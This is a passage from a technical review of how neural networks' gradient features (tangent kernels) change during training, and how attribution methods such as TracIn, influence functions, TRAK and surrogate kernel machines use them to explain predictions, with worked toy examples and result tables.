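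*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest contrast. It compares publicly released models with their linearised versions. Developers had trained some of the models with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. They had trained others with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model writes its own answers and receives a reward for those that pass an automatic check.

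| Model before fine-tuning | Model after fine-tuning | Method | KL divergence from the linearised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | 12.73 |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | RLVR | 0.06 |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | RLVR | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised | 17.946 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | RLVR | 0.042 |
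| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B-Preview | RLVR | 0.052 |

After RLVR, the models were very close to their linearised versions, but after supervised fine-tuning they were far from them. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the runs also differed in their data and often in their starting model. Nguyen and colleagues also measured the tangent kernel directly in the feed-forward layers of a model with 3 billion weights. Most of the kernel's entries hardly changed under RLVR but changed a lot under supervised fine-tuning.

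But RLVR is not always lazy. When Nguyen and colleagues continued training only on hard mathematics problems, the linear approximation began to break down. The model solved more of the problems that the original model couldn't, but it could no longer solve some easy ones.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* that most weights and the logarithms of output probabilities change almost linearly during training. This is linearity in time, whereas the lazy regime requires the output to be linear in the weights. The two don't always occur together. With fixed features and squared error, for example, the output is linear in the weights but approaches its target exponentially over time.

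### Fixed in fine-tuning, learned in pretraining

When fine-tuning is lazy, its features are the gradients at the pretrained weights. These gradients depend on the pretraining data, so they are not predefined in Domingos's sense. For example, reinforcement learning hardly changed DeepScaleR's gradients, but the model started from DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which came from supervised fine-tuning that was far from linear.

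The one-weight model shows how earlier labels affect lazy fine-tuning. Suppose we pretrain it on *x* = 1, then fine-tune it on the same input with a target 0.01 higher. The weight hardly moves in fine-tuning, so the gradient features stay almost fixed. But the effect on the prediction at *x* = 2 depends on the pretraining target:

| Pretraining | Pretrained weight | Feature at *x* = 1 | Feature at *x* = 2 | Rise in prediction at *x* = 2 |
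|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.020 |
| Target 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.030 |
| Target 4 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 0.033 |

An explanation based only on the fine-tuning examples would treat the similarity between the two inputs as given, although the pretraining label helped determine it. It would also leave the bias f₀(*x*) unexplained. In fine-tuning, this bias is the pretrained model's entire output on the query. In the second row of the table, the bias is 4, and fine-tuning added 0.03.

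## How gradient features change in trained networks

Outside the lazy regime, training changes a network's gradient features, and the training data help determine how. The three-weight network shows this with a single training example. Its output is a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and its weights start at a = 1 and b₁ = b₂ = 0. The tangent kernel is (b·*x*)(b·*x*′) + a²(*x*·*x*′), which at the start equals the dot product of the two inputs. The input (1, 1) is therefore equally similar to (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.707 between the gradient features in both cases.

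Suppose we train this network by gradient flow on (1, 0) with target 20/9. The weights a and b₁ grow, keeping a² − b₁² at its starting value of 1, until a·b₁ reaches the target. This gives a = 5/3 and b₁ = 4/3, while b₂ stays at zero. Training on (0, 1) instead gives the same result with b₁ and b₂ swapped.

| Training example | Cosine of (1, 1) with (1, 0) | Cosine of (1, 1) with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
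| None | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| (1, 0) | 0.788 | 0.615 |
| (0, 1) | 0.615 | 0.788 |

The architecture and starting weights are the same in both runs, so the difference comes from the data. The labels alone can produce such a difference, as in the earlier example with P and Q. Suppose each run trains on both inputs, and the runs differ only in which input has target 20/9 and which has target 0. The input with target 0 never moves the weights, because the output on it is correct from the start. Each run therefore ends with the same kernel as before.

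### How to measure the change

To follow a real network, researchers compute the tangent kernel between all pairs in a fixed sample of inputs and track the resulting matrix during training. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, compare two such matrices by their kernel distance:

distance(*K*, *K*′) = 1 − Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*K*′ᵢⱼ / (‖*K*‖ ‖*K*′‖)

Here ‖*K*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *K*. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, with each treated as one long list of numbers. It is zero if the matrices differ only in overall scale.

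For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix starts with 1 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The run on (1, 0) ends with 4.56 and 2.78 on the diagonal, at a kernel distance of 0.028 from the start. Kernel distance is one minus a cosine, which is small even at moderate angles, and 0.028 corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees. The final kernels of the two runs are 0.111 apart, about four times the distance of either from the start.

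Kernel velocity is the kernel distance between two nearby moments in training, divided by the time between them. Fort and colleagues use a gap of 0.4 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. For small changes, the distance grows with the square of the angle between the two kernels, so velocities can be compared only if they use the same gap.

Neither measure tells us whether the labels caused the change. Kernel-target alignment comes closer, because it compares the matrix with the list of training targets y:

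alignment = yᵀ*K*y / (‖y‖² ‖*K*‖)

Alignment reaches 1 when the kernel between any two inputs is proportional to the product of their targets. In the three-weight network with targets 20/9 and 0, alignment rises from 0.707 to 0.854 during training. The same final kernel has an alignment of only 0.521 with the swapped targets.

### The first epochs

The main measurements of kernel change date from 2020 to 2022 and come from small image classifiers. Fort and colleagues trained the 20-layer network ResNet20 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on the similar 100-class CIFAR-100. Kernel velocity was high at first, fell within a few epochs, and then levelled off above zero. The same pattern appeared with a constant step size, so the slowdown did not occur only because many training schedules reduce the step size partway through.

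They also tested how useful the changed features were. They trained the network normally up to a chosen epoch, then replaced it with its linear approximation at the current weights, which fixed the gradient features, and continued training. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the test error of using the linear approximation from the start. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs, or 15 to 45% of training, essentially matched the fully trained network.

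Part of the remaining gap came from step size. When Fort and colleagues instead continued ordinary training with very small steps, the network beat the linear approximation only if they switched to small steps in the first few epochs. After that, fixed features were enough to describe training with small steps, but not yet training with the usual large ones.

In another experiment, copies of a partly trained network were trained on differently ordered batches. Copies made in the first two or three epochs usually ended up in separate low-loss regions of weight space, and their final kernels differed more than those of copies made later. The final features therefore depend partly on random batch order, even when the data and the starting weights are identical.

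### Refitting the kernel from zero

The switching experiment has a weakness as a test of the features. The linear approximation keeps the function that the network has already learned, so a late switch would match the full network even if its features were poor. A stricter test discards that function and fits a new kernel machine from zero, using only the features. The one-weight model, which predicts 4 at *x* = 2 after full training, gives different results under the two tests:

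| Weight at the switch | Linear approximation, training continued | Features only, refitted from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.83 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.99 | 4.42 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.50 |

The first method has to converge to the trained model's prediction, but the second does not.

Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, used the stricter test. The after kernel is the tangent kernel at the trained weights, and the initial kernel is the one at the starting weights. Long trained small networks to distinguish the digit 3 from 8, the digit 5 from 6, or photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. At several points in training, he used the network's current kernel to fit a support vector machine to all the training data. He averaged each result over ten runs.

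For fully connected networks on digits and a convolutional network on cats and dogs, the after kernel gave a much lower test error than the initial kernel. For the convolutional network on digits, the initial kernel was already good. Where the kernel improved a lot, most of the improvement came in the first few epochs. For much of training, the support vector machine was more accurate than the network that supplied its kernel, but the network later caught up. Long concluded that training first learns the kernel and then the classifier that uses it.

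He also tested how the features had changed by swapping the top-left and bottom-right quarters of an image, which disrupts its layout but leaves most local detail intact. As the convolutional networks trained, the gradient features of the original and altered images became less similar, so the features increasingly reflected the whole layout. Fully connected networks ended up less sensitive to the swap than they had been at the start.

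In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) asked how much data it takes to form a good kernel. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish dogs from horses in a large set of generated images that resemble CIFAR-10. When they refitted the after kernel on as many examples as the network had seen, it performed about as well as the network. This held whether they reused the same examples or drew new ones, so using the same labels twice does not explain the match.

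They then refit on 500 examples each time and varied only how many examples the network had trained on beforehand. The after kernel kept improving as that number grew, up to the largest training set of about a million images. Since the architecture and the refitting were the same each time, this is strong evidence that the features contain information from the training data.

Vyas and colleagues also measured how quickly each model's test error falls as the number of examples n grows. The error is roughly proportional to n^(−β), so a larger β means the error falls faster as data is added.

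| Model | Exponent β | Reduction in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Initial kernel | 0.185 | 35% |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 39% |
| After kernel from 16,000 examples | 0.103 | 21% |
| After kernel from 64,000 examples | 0.097 | 20% |
| Network | 0.307 | 51% |

The two after kernels have lower exponents than even the initial kernel. This is probably because they already reflect the examples that shaped them, so refitting on more data adds less. The network gains more because it also learns new features from each larger training set. It lost part of its advantage when made very wide. With 4,000 training images, its test error first fell as the width grew, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel.

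### Fast and then slow, or steady

Vyas and colleagues disagree with Fort and Long about whether kernel learning has a distinct fast phase. In their own training run on 64,000 images, the kernel's test error hardly changed for the first half epoch. It then fell along a straight line on a log-log plot of error against time, with no break before training error dropped below 5% at about epoch 32.

The two descriptions can fit the same curve. If the error falls as one over the square root of time, it halves between epochs 1 and 4 and again between epochs 4 and 16. This looks like a fast phase followed by a slow one on ordinary axes and like a straight line on logarithmic axes. Under either description, most of the absolute improvement comes early. Vyas and colleagues accept that their data are compatible with the earlier experiments, but they argue that the later improvement still matters because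 a kernel taken at epoch 10 or 32 gained less from extra data than the network did.

### Why the features align with the labels

In the three-weight network, training on (1, 0) raises b₁. This increases the hidden unit's value for inputs with a positive x₁, and that value is one entry of their gradient features. The features of these inputs therefore become longer and more alike. The tangent kernel between these inputs grows, so the next step changes their outputs more.

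In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) found a similar process in deeper networks. They split each change in the network's function into components along the eigenvectors of the tangent kernel. As in the lazy regime, the function changes faster along eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues, but here the eigenvalues and eigenvectors also change. In a network that learned to tell points inside a disk from points outside it, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues came to show the circular boundary between the classes.

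A larger test used VGG19, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. The kernel was computed on batches of 100 images with 10 outputs per image, which gives 1,000 eigenvalues. By the time the network fitted its training data, the largest and the average eigenvalue had both grown more than a hundredfold. The growth was very uneven, with the top 40 eigenvalues making up over 70% of the total.

Baratin and colleagues summarise this unevenness with the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues after scaling them to sum to 1. It equals the number of eigenvalues if they are all the same and approaches 1 if a single one dominates. In VGG19, it fell to less than a tenth of its initial value early in training. Alignment with the labels, measured after subtracting the average feature vector, rose at the same time.

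They also randomised some of the training labels. While test accuracy was rising, the kernel aligned better with the correct labels of test images than with the partly random labels of training images. In another experiment, they added 1,000 harder examples, either digits with random labels or Japanese characters, to 10,000 MNIST digits. Alignment rose faster and further on the ordinary digits. The features thus adapted to patterns shared by many examples before adapting to individual labels.

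### Alignment before the loss falls

If features change while the network is learning its outputs, no single kernel describes the whole training run. In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) identified conditions under which the features change first. They call this silent alignment because the kernel takes on its final shape before the loss falls noticeably. It requires very small starting weights, and inputs that vary equally in every direction (whitened data).

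The three-weight network shows the effect if a starts at 0.01 instead of 1. We again train on (1, 0) with target 20/9:

| Time | Cosine of (1, 1) with (1, 0) | Output on (1, 0), as a share of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0.783 | 0.008% |
| 0.90 | 0.812 | 0.06% |
| 1.35 | 0.816 | 0.5% |
| 2.56 | 0.816 | 50% |

The cosine settles before the output reaches 1% of the target. After that, the kernel grows in scale but keeps its shape. By contrast, if a starts at 1, the cosine is 0.766 when the output is halfway to the target and later rises to 0.788.

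Atanasov and colleagues proved that a network with silent alignment learns a function close to the kernel regression solution with its after kernel. The coefficients in this solution are the same for every query, unlike those in Domingos's formula, so it is a kernel machine in the ordinary sense. The result supports Domingos's view that a deep network can be a kernel machine but contradicts his claim that the features are predefined, because the kernel depends on the labels.

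Linear networks are a weak test of the idea because, as Atanasov and colleagues show, regression with the kernel from any moment of training gives the same final function. Their experiments with nonlinear networks are more informative. They trained a ReLU network on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones. The kernel's alignment settled at around time 50, while its scale and the loss began to change at around time 300. Regression with the kernel from the end of training closely reproduced the network's outputs on test images, but regression with the initial kernel did not.

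Ordinary images are far from white, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. When Atanasov and colleagues reduced the whitening on CIFAR-10 images, the kernel kept changing shape as the loss fell. The after kernel no longer matched the network's outputs closely, though it still predicted them much better than the initial kernel did.

### Step size and the edge of stability

Researchers have recently found that the step size also affects the features. Gradient descent becomes unstable if the loss curves too sharply. In a direction with curvature λ, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the distance grows if λ is above 2/η. In practice, the largest curvature, called the sharpness, often rises to about 2/η and then oscillates around it, a behavior known as the edge of stability.

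Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained networks from the same starting weights with different step sizes until they reached about the same loss. Larger steps led to higher kernel-target alignment. In a fully connected network with four layers, trained on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, alignment rose fastest while the sharpness was falling:

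| Training steps | Sharpness | Change in alignment | Change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72–75 | Falling | +0.0086 | +0.0029 |
| 75–96 | Rising | +0.0065 | +0.0003 |
| 96–102 | Falling | +0.0287 | +0.0048 |
| 102–117 | Rising | −0.0210 | −0.0014 |
| 117–120 | Falling | +0.0195 | +0.0065 |

A small vision transformer showed the same pattern, and Jiang and colleagues report similar results for language transformers and for training with mini-batches.

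They explain the effect in a two-layer linear network, whose tangent kernel has the same two parts as the three-weight network's. The first part is the dot product of the inputs, multiplied by the squared size of the output weights. The second is the product of the hidden values, which line up with the targets. When the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the outputs overshoot back and forth, which shrinks the output weights but enlarges the hidden values. As a result, the second part, which reflects the labels, makes up more of the kernel.

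To test whether falling sharpness causes the alignment, Jiang and colleagues used a modified gradient flow that penalizes sharpness and closely tracks the average path of gradient descent. When they removed the penalty partway through, alignment was lower for the rest of the run.

Domingos's identity is exact for ordinary gradient flow, which has no step size and therefore no edge of stability. The finding also fits Long's earlier result that larger steps give better kernels. Long stopped every run at the same training loss, so a closer fit to the training data does not explain that result.

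### Training the kernel directly

If ordinary training improves the kernel as a by-product, one could also train the kernel on purpose. Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, adjust a network's weights only to improve its tangent kernel and ignore the network's own output. Their objective is the Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator (KARE), which estimates the error of kernel regression on new data from the training data alone:

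KARE = (1/n) yᵀ(*K*/n + zI)⁻²y / [(1/n) tr (*K*/n + zI)⁻¹]²

Here z is the strength of a penalty on large weights, I is the identity matrix, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The numerator is the average squared error on the training examples, up to a factor of z². The denominator is small if the kernel is flexible enough to fit almost any labels. A kernel therefore scores well only if it fits these labels better than its general flexibility would lead us to expect.

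Schwab and colleagues compared the methods on 121 small classification datasets:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Kernel trained with KARE | 85.45% |
| After kernel of an ordinary network | 85.13% |
| Standard tangent kernel, not trained | 82.70% |
| Ordinary network | 79.37% |

The test accuracies for the two trained kernels are the best over a range of settings, which inflates both. The other two figures come from an earlier benchmark, so the gap of about six points between the network and its after kernel is not a fair measure of their difference. The first two rows are more comparable, and their accuracies are almost equal. KARE had a clearer advantage in separate tests with 1,000 training examples, on MNIST digits and on particle physics data. KARE does not yet scale to large datasets as neural networks do.

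In the same work, adding the trained network's output to the after kernel's predictions made them worse. On these small tasks, the gradient features alone contained what the network had learned, and those features came from training on the labels.

### Similarity before and after training

The changes are also visible in the similarities between individual images. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel computed the cosine between the gradient features of every pair among 100 images, ten from each class, for convolutional networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. Before training, similarities within and between classes were mixed. After training, images of the same class had highly similar features, while similarities between classes were close to zero.

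In a simpler task, they classified points as lying on a circle or inside it. For several chosen points, they found the 100 nearest training points. These neighbours came from both classes when measured by ordinary distance, but increasingly from the same class as training went on when measured by gradient similarity. A search for the most similar training examples by gradient similarity would therefore return a different list before and after training, even with the same query and architecture.

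Guo, He and Morel also trained a network only on the digits 0 to 4 and drew a two-dimensional map of its gradient features. The five trained digits formed separate clusters, but the digits 5 to 9 did not. Such maps can distort distances, and these come from single networks rather than many runs. But they are consistent with the larger studies, and they show that the grouping depends on which classes were in the training set.

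### Fixed late, not beforehand

The best evidence for Domingos's argument in these experiments is that features often settle well before training ends. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* found this in convolutional networks, and a vision transformer behaved similarly in *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026). Its tangent kernel on ten training points looked virtually the same from epoch 219 to the end of an 800-epoch run, although ten points are a very small sample. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable during fine-tuning if the pretrained network is wide enough, and the result covers transformers.

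Schwab and colleagues give a formula for what follows once the kernel has settled. If it stays nearly constant after time T, the output at a later time t is approximately

f(*x*; *w*(t)) ≈ f(*x*; *w*(T)) + Σᵢ cᵢ K(*x*, *x*ᵢ; *w*(T))

where the coefficients cᵢ do not depend on the query. From T onwards, training does fit a linear model on fixed features, much as Domingos described. But as in lazy fine-tuning, both the kernel and the first term depend on earlier training data, and the sum does not divide the first term among the training examples. How much of the output this leaves unexplained depends on when the features settle. With silent alignment, the first term is close to zero and the sum explains almost the whole output. In ResNet20, the network had already learned a great deal by the time fixed features could match full training.

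## How gradient similarity is turned into explanations

Training data attribution scores each training example by its effect on a model's behaviour, such as its output on a query. Many methods compute these scores from gradient features. Training changes these features, so each method must specify which weights it uses to compute them. It must also specify whether a score depends on the model's error on the training example, as the contributions in Domingos's identity do.

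### A common formula

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, wrote the main methods in one form. Suppose training counts example i slightly more heavily in the loss. The network's weights then move in the direction −R∇ℓᵢ, where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss and R is a matrix that describes how training responds. By the chain rule, ∇ℓᵢ is the loss derivative L′ᵢ times the gradient feature of *x*ᵢ. If B′ is the rate at which the behaviour changes with the output on the query *x*, the effect on the behaviour is approximately proportional to

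score = −B′ × [∇f(*x*)ᵀ R ∇f(*x*ᵢ)] × L′ᵢ

B′ is the behaviour signal. It equals 1 when we explain the output itself, and the query's loss derivative when we explain the query's loss. L′ᵢ is the training signal. The bracketed term is a kernel between the query and the training example, and it reduces to the tangent kernel if R is the identity matrix. For a network with several outputs, both signals are vectors and the kernel is a matrix.

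The stopping-distance model shows how much each part matters. Suppose its training set now has three measurements: 6.5 metres at speed 1, 14.5 at speed 2 and 33.5 at speed 3. No choice of weights fits all three, and the best fit for squared error has the familiar weights (2, 3). It predicts 56 metres at speed 4. These are the scores for that prediction:

| Training example | Error (actual minus predicted) | Dot product | Cosine | Dot product × error | Influence function |
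|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 1 | 1.5 | 20 | 0.857 | 30 | −2.05 |
| Speed 2 | −1.5 | 72 | 0.976 | −108 | 0.95 |
| Speed 3 | 0.5 | 156 | 0.997 | 78 | 1.11 |

The dot products and cosines are all positive. Multiplying by the error reverses the sign for speed 2, because its measured distance lies below the curve and a training step on it would lower the prediction. The influence function in the last column also accounts for how the model refits the other measurements. If speed 1 counts more heavily, the refitted model has a larger w₁ but a smaller w₂, which lowers the prediction at speed 4. So the same example supports the prediction by one method and opposes it by another, although the model and features are identical.

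### Similarity at the final weights

The simplest method computes the gradient features of the query and all training examples at the final weights, then ranks the examples by dot product or cosine. It uses neither labels nor a record of training, and most of the computation goes into finding one gradient per example for each output. Li and colleagues show that for a linear model on fixed features, the dot product still gives exactly how much the query's output would rise after one artificial step that pushes up the output on the training example, regardless of that example's label.

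Ignoring the labels can make the ranking useless. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the labels wrong, then tried to find the wrong labels from their effect on correctly labelled images. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.2 for a random one here. Similarity by the last layer's tangent kernel, which ignores the labels, scored 0.197, while dot products of loss gradients, which contain both signals, scored 0.401.

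A second experiment added the signals to a different similarity measure, based on a language model's hidden activations. The model had been fine-tuned on 5,000 science questions, 500 of them with wrong answers. Activation similarity alone scored 0.100 at finding the wrong answers, which is chance level, and adding both signals raised the score to 0.984. Neither signal was enough by itself. The score also depended on which layer the activations came from, and the last layer reached only 0.320 with both signals.

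Loss gradients at the final weights can understate a training example's influence, because the training signal is close to zero for any example the model has fitted. In the one-weight model trained only on *x* = 1, the final loss gradient is zero, although this example produced the entire output of 4 at *x* = 2.

Dividing loss gradients by their lengths gives cosines, which discard the size of both signals. If the network has a single output, only the signals' signs remain. An example that the network already fits well then counts as much as one that it gets badly wrong. Cosines also no longer add up to a change in the output. However, they stop a few examples with very long gradients from dominating every list, and *Gradient Kernel Regression* (Calder, 2021) uses them because training makes the unnormalised kernel numerically unstable.

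### TracIn

In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) instead measure the signals during training. Their method, TracIn, starts from an ideal case in which every step uses a single training example. It credits each example with the drop in the query's loss at the steps that use it, so the credits add up exactly to the total drop.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls this ideal unrealistic because training on one example at a time is far too slow. With mini-batches, there is no obvious way to divide the exact effect of a step among the examples in the batch. Garima and colleagues therefore use a first-order approximation, which splits into one term per example. On MNIST, the approximate and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978.

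Even this version would mean replaying the whole training run for each new query. The practical version uses only checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training:

TracIn(*x*ᵢ, *x*) = Σ꜀ η꜀ ∇ℓ(*x*ᵢ; *w*꜀) · ∇ℓ(*x*; *w*꜀)

Here η꜀ is the step size at checkpoint c. A positive score means that training on the example tends to lower the query's loss. The sum is a sampled version of the loss path kernel that Chen, Wang and colleagues integrate over all of training. If we replace the query's loss gradient with the query's gradient feature, the sum instead approximates the loss-weighted path kernel. The negative of this kernel is the training example's contribution to the output.

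The one-weight model shows what sampling loses. Two units of time under gradient flow bring its output at *x* = 2 to 3.99, all of it due to the one training example. Suppose each checkpoint stands for an equal stretch of training that ends at that checkpoint:

| Checkpoints | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|
| Final weights only | 0.05 |
| 4, evenly spaced | 3.00 |
| 8, evenly spaced | 3.57 |
| Whole path | 3.99 |

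With many training examples, such errors can change the ranking. An example learned before the first checkpoint has little loss gradient left, so it receives too little credit. Garima and colleagues found that checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly were the most informative, and that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last one. On CIFAR-10 with some labels deliberately changed, the checkpoint from epoch 30 revealed more mislabelled deer and frogs, while the one from epoch 150 revealed more mislabelled trucks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, still lists relying on selected checkpoints as a possible source of inaccuracy.

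If the model cannot fit its data, the contributions of individual training examples can instead grow without limit. In the stopping-distance model with three measurements, the errors never reach zero. Late in training, each further unit of training time adds 30 metres to the contribution of the measurement at speed 1, subtracts 108 from that at speed 2 and adds 78 to that at speed 3. These changes cancel, so the prediction stays at 56 metres, but the size of each contribution depends on when training stops.

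Using the query's loss requires a label, and it gives little weight to moments in training when that loss was already low, even if the output was still changing. In the label-noise experiment of Li and colleagues, TracIn scored 0.349 when used to explain the loss on correctly labelled images and 0.602 when used to explain the logit of the correct class. Logits are not always the better choice, since switching from the loss to the logit reduced the score of an influence-function method from 0.535 to 0.421.

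The TracIn formula can also score examples that were never in the training set. Garima and colleagues interpret such a score as an estimate of the influence the example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint. A high score alone therefore does not show that an example was used in training.

### Making the gradients shorter

TracIn needs a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint. With a billion weights and a million examples, storing them would take about 4,000 terabytes per checkpoint. In several experiments, Garima and colleagues used only the last layer's weights. For that layer, the dot product of two examples' loss gradients equals the dot product of their activations times the dot product of their output errors. This takes little compute, but it leaves out the gradient features of every earlier layer.

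Random projection keeps all the layers. It multiplies each gradient by the same matrix of random numbers, which turns a billion entries into, say, 10,240. Storing the gradients of a million examples then takes only about 41 gigabytes. With suitable scaling, dot products remain correct on average, but each one is noisy. For two gradients with no real similarity, the noise in the cosine has a standard deviation of about 1/√10,240, or 0.01. Among a million unrelated examples, the largest cosine with a query would be around 0.05 by chance, so a search for the most similar examples works only if their real similarities are well above that level.

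### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would change if the model were refitted to the whole training set with one example counting slightly more or less. They assume that the final weights minimise a strictly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction. The minimum then moves by an amount proportional to −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, where H is the Hessian of the training loss, so R in the common formula is H⁻¹.

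The inverse makes the kernel smaller in directions where the other training examples strongly constrain the weights and larger where they do not. For a million weights, H has 10¹² entries, so Koh and Liang never build it. They repeatedly multiply H by vectors until they have H⁻¹ times the query's gradient. Each multiplication takes about as much compute as calculating one gradient per training example. They then compute each training example's score with one dot product.

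Removing the parts of the influence formula one at a time tests whether each is necessary. In a logistic regression model that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7, the formula overestimated the influence of many examples when the training signal was removed. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a 7, because pixel values are never negative and so neither are their dot products, but many of those images were actually harmful.

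Neural networks violate the assumptions, since their loss is not convex and training often stops before reaching a minimum. In that case, Koh and Liang use a convex quadratic approximation of the loss around the final weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the method to language models with at least 810 million weights, using an approximation of the curvature called EK-FAC that takes less compute. The models had only been pretrained, so the scores concern which training texts made the model able to produce a response, not why a later fine-tuned assistant gave it.

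The choice of R can matter more than any approximation. Li and colleagues ranked training images for a logistic regression model by the effect of one gradient step, by the effect of five steps and by the inverse Hessian. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The one-step and five-step rankings agreed closely (τ = 0.957), but the one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings were nearly unrelated (τ = 0.043). This low agreement doesn't mean that either ranking is wrong, because they measure different effects.

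### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, combine curvature with random projection. The name stands for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel". For a classifier that gives the correct class a probability p, they define the output as f = ln(p/(1 − p)). The usual loss, −ln p, then equals ln(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which is the loss of logistic regression. They replace the network with its linear approximation at the final weights, which turns it into a logistic regression on gradient features, and project those features to a manageable length. Statisticians already have a formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression, and a simplified version of it gives the score:

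score = φ(*x*)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(*x*ᵢ) × (1 − pᵢ)

Here φ(*x*) is the projected gradient feature of *x*, and Φ is the matrix of these features for all training examples. The training signal is 1 − pᵢ, and the behaviour signal is 1 because the method explains f itself. Park and colleagues note that the same score follows from influence functions if one approximates the Hessian without the network's own second derivatives.

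They left out two factors of the original formula after finding that these had little effect in their experiments. One of them corrects for leverage, which in linear regression is the amount by which an example's prediction rises when its own target rises by 1. In the stopping-distance model, the example at speed 1 has a leverage of 0.526. Its influence on the prediction at speed 4 is −2.05, so the estimate without the correction is that removing the example would raise that prediction by 2.05 metres. Dividing by 1 − 0.526 gives 4.33 metres, which matches the rise found by refitting the model without the example. The correction is large because there are only three examples. In a large training set, most examples have very little leverage.

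To reduce the effects of random starting weights and batch order, TRAK averages over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data. Training these networks often takes most of the compute. Because of the averaging, the features do not have to come from the network that made the prediction. Finally, TRAK sets small scores to zero and shrinks the others by a fixed amount, on the assumption that each prediction depends on only a few training examples.

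### Surrogate kernel machines

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the network, so that one can explain the surrogate instead. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, compute gradient features at the final weights and fit a new kernel machine to the original training labels. Their main kernel, the trace kernel, adds up the dot products of the gradients for each class and normalises the total so that it behaves like a cosine. For class c, the score of training example i is

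score = W꜀ᵢ K(*x*, *x*ᵢ) + b꜀/N

W꜀ᵢ is the fitted coefficient, b꜀ the fitted constant and N the number of training examples. The scores add up exactly to the surrogate's output for that class, although spreading the constant equally over the examples is only a convention. The network's own errors play no direct part, because the fitted coefficients replace them. (The "kernel surrogate models" in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* are different, since their kernel compares subsets of training tasks.)

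The methods can now be set side by side:

| Method | Weights used | Behaviour signal | Kernel | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product or cosine | Final | Dropped | Tangent kernel, or its cosine | Dropped |
| TracIn | Checkpoints | Query's loss derivative | Tangent kernel at each checkpoint | Loss derivative |
| Influence functions | Final | Query's loss derivative | With inverse Hessian | Loss derivative |
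| TRAK | Final, in several networks | 1 | Projected, with inverse of ΦᵀΦ | 1 − pᵢ |
| Surrogate kernel machine | Final | 1 | Trace kernel | Fitted coefficient |

None of these methods uses the network's weights from before training. If gradient features were fully predefined, those weights would be enough to measure similarity.

### How well the surrogates match

Engel and colleagues measured agreement between the network and its surrogate with Kendall's τ, computed on the probabilities each gave to the correct class of test examples. A τ of 0.7 means that both models give the higher probability to the same example in 85% of pairs.

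| Network | Task | Network's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy relative to the network | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, two classes | 99.6% | +0.03 points | 0.71 |
| Convolutional | MNIST, two classes | 98.4% | −0.2 | 0.86 |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10, two classes | 94.9% | −2.1 | 0.71 |
| Convolutional | Fashion images, two classes | 98.0% | −2.2 | 0.88 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | −0.3 | 0.78 |
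| ResNet34 | CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | −0.3 | 0.79 |
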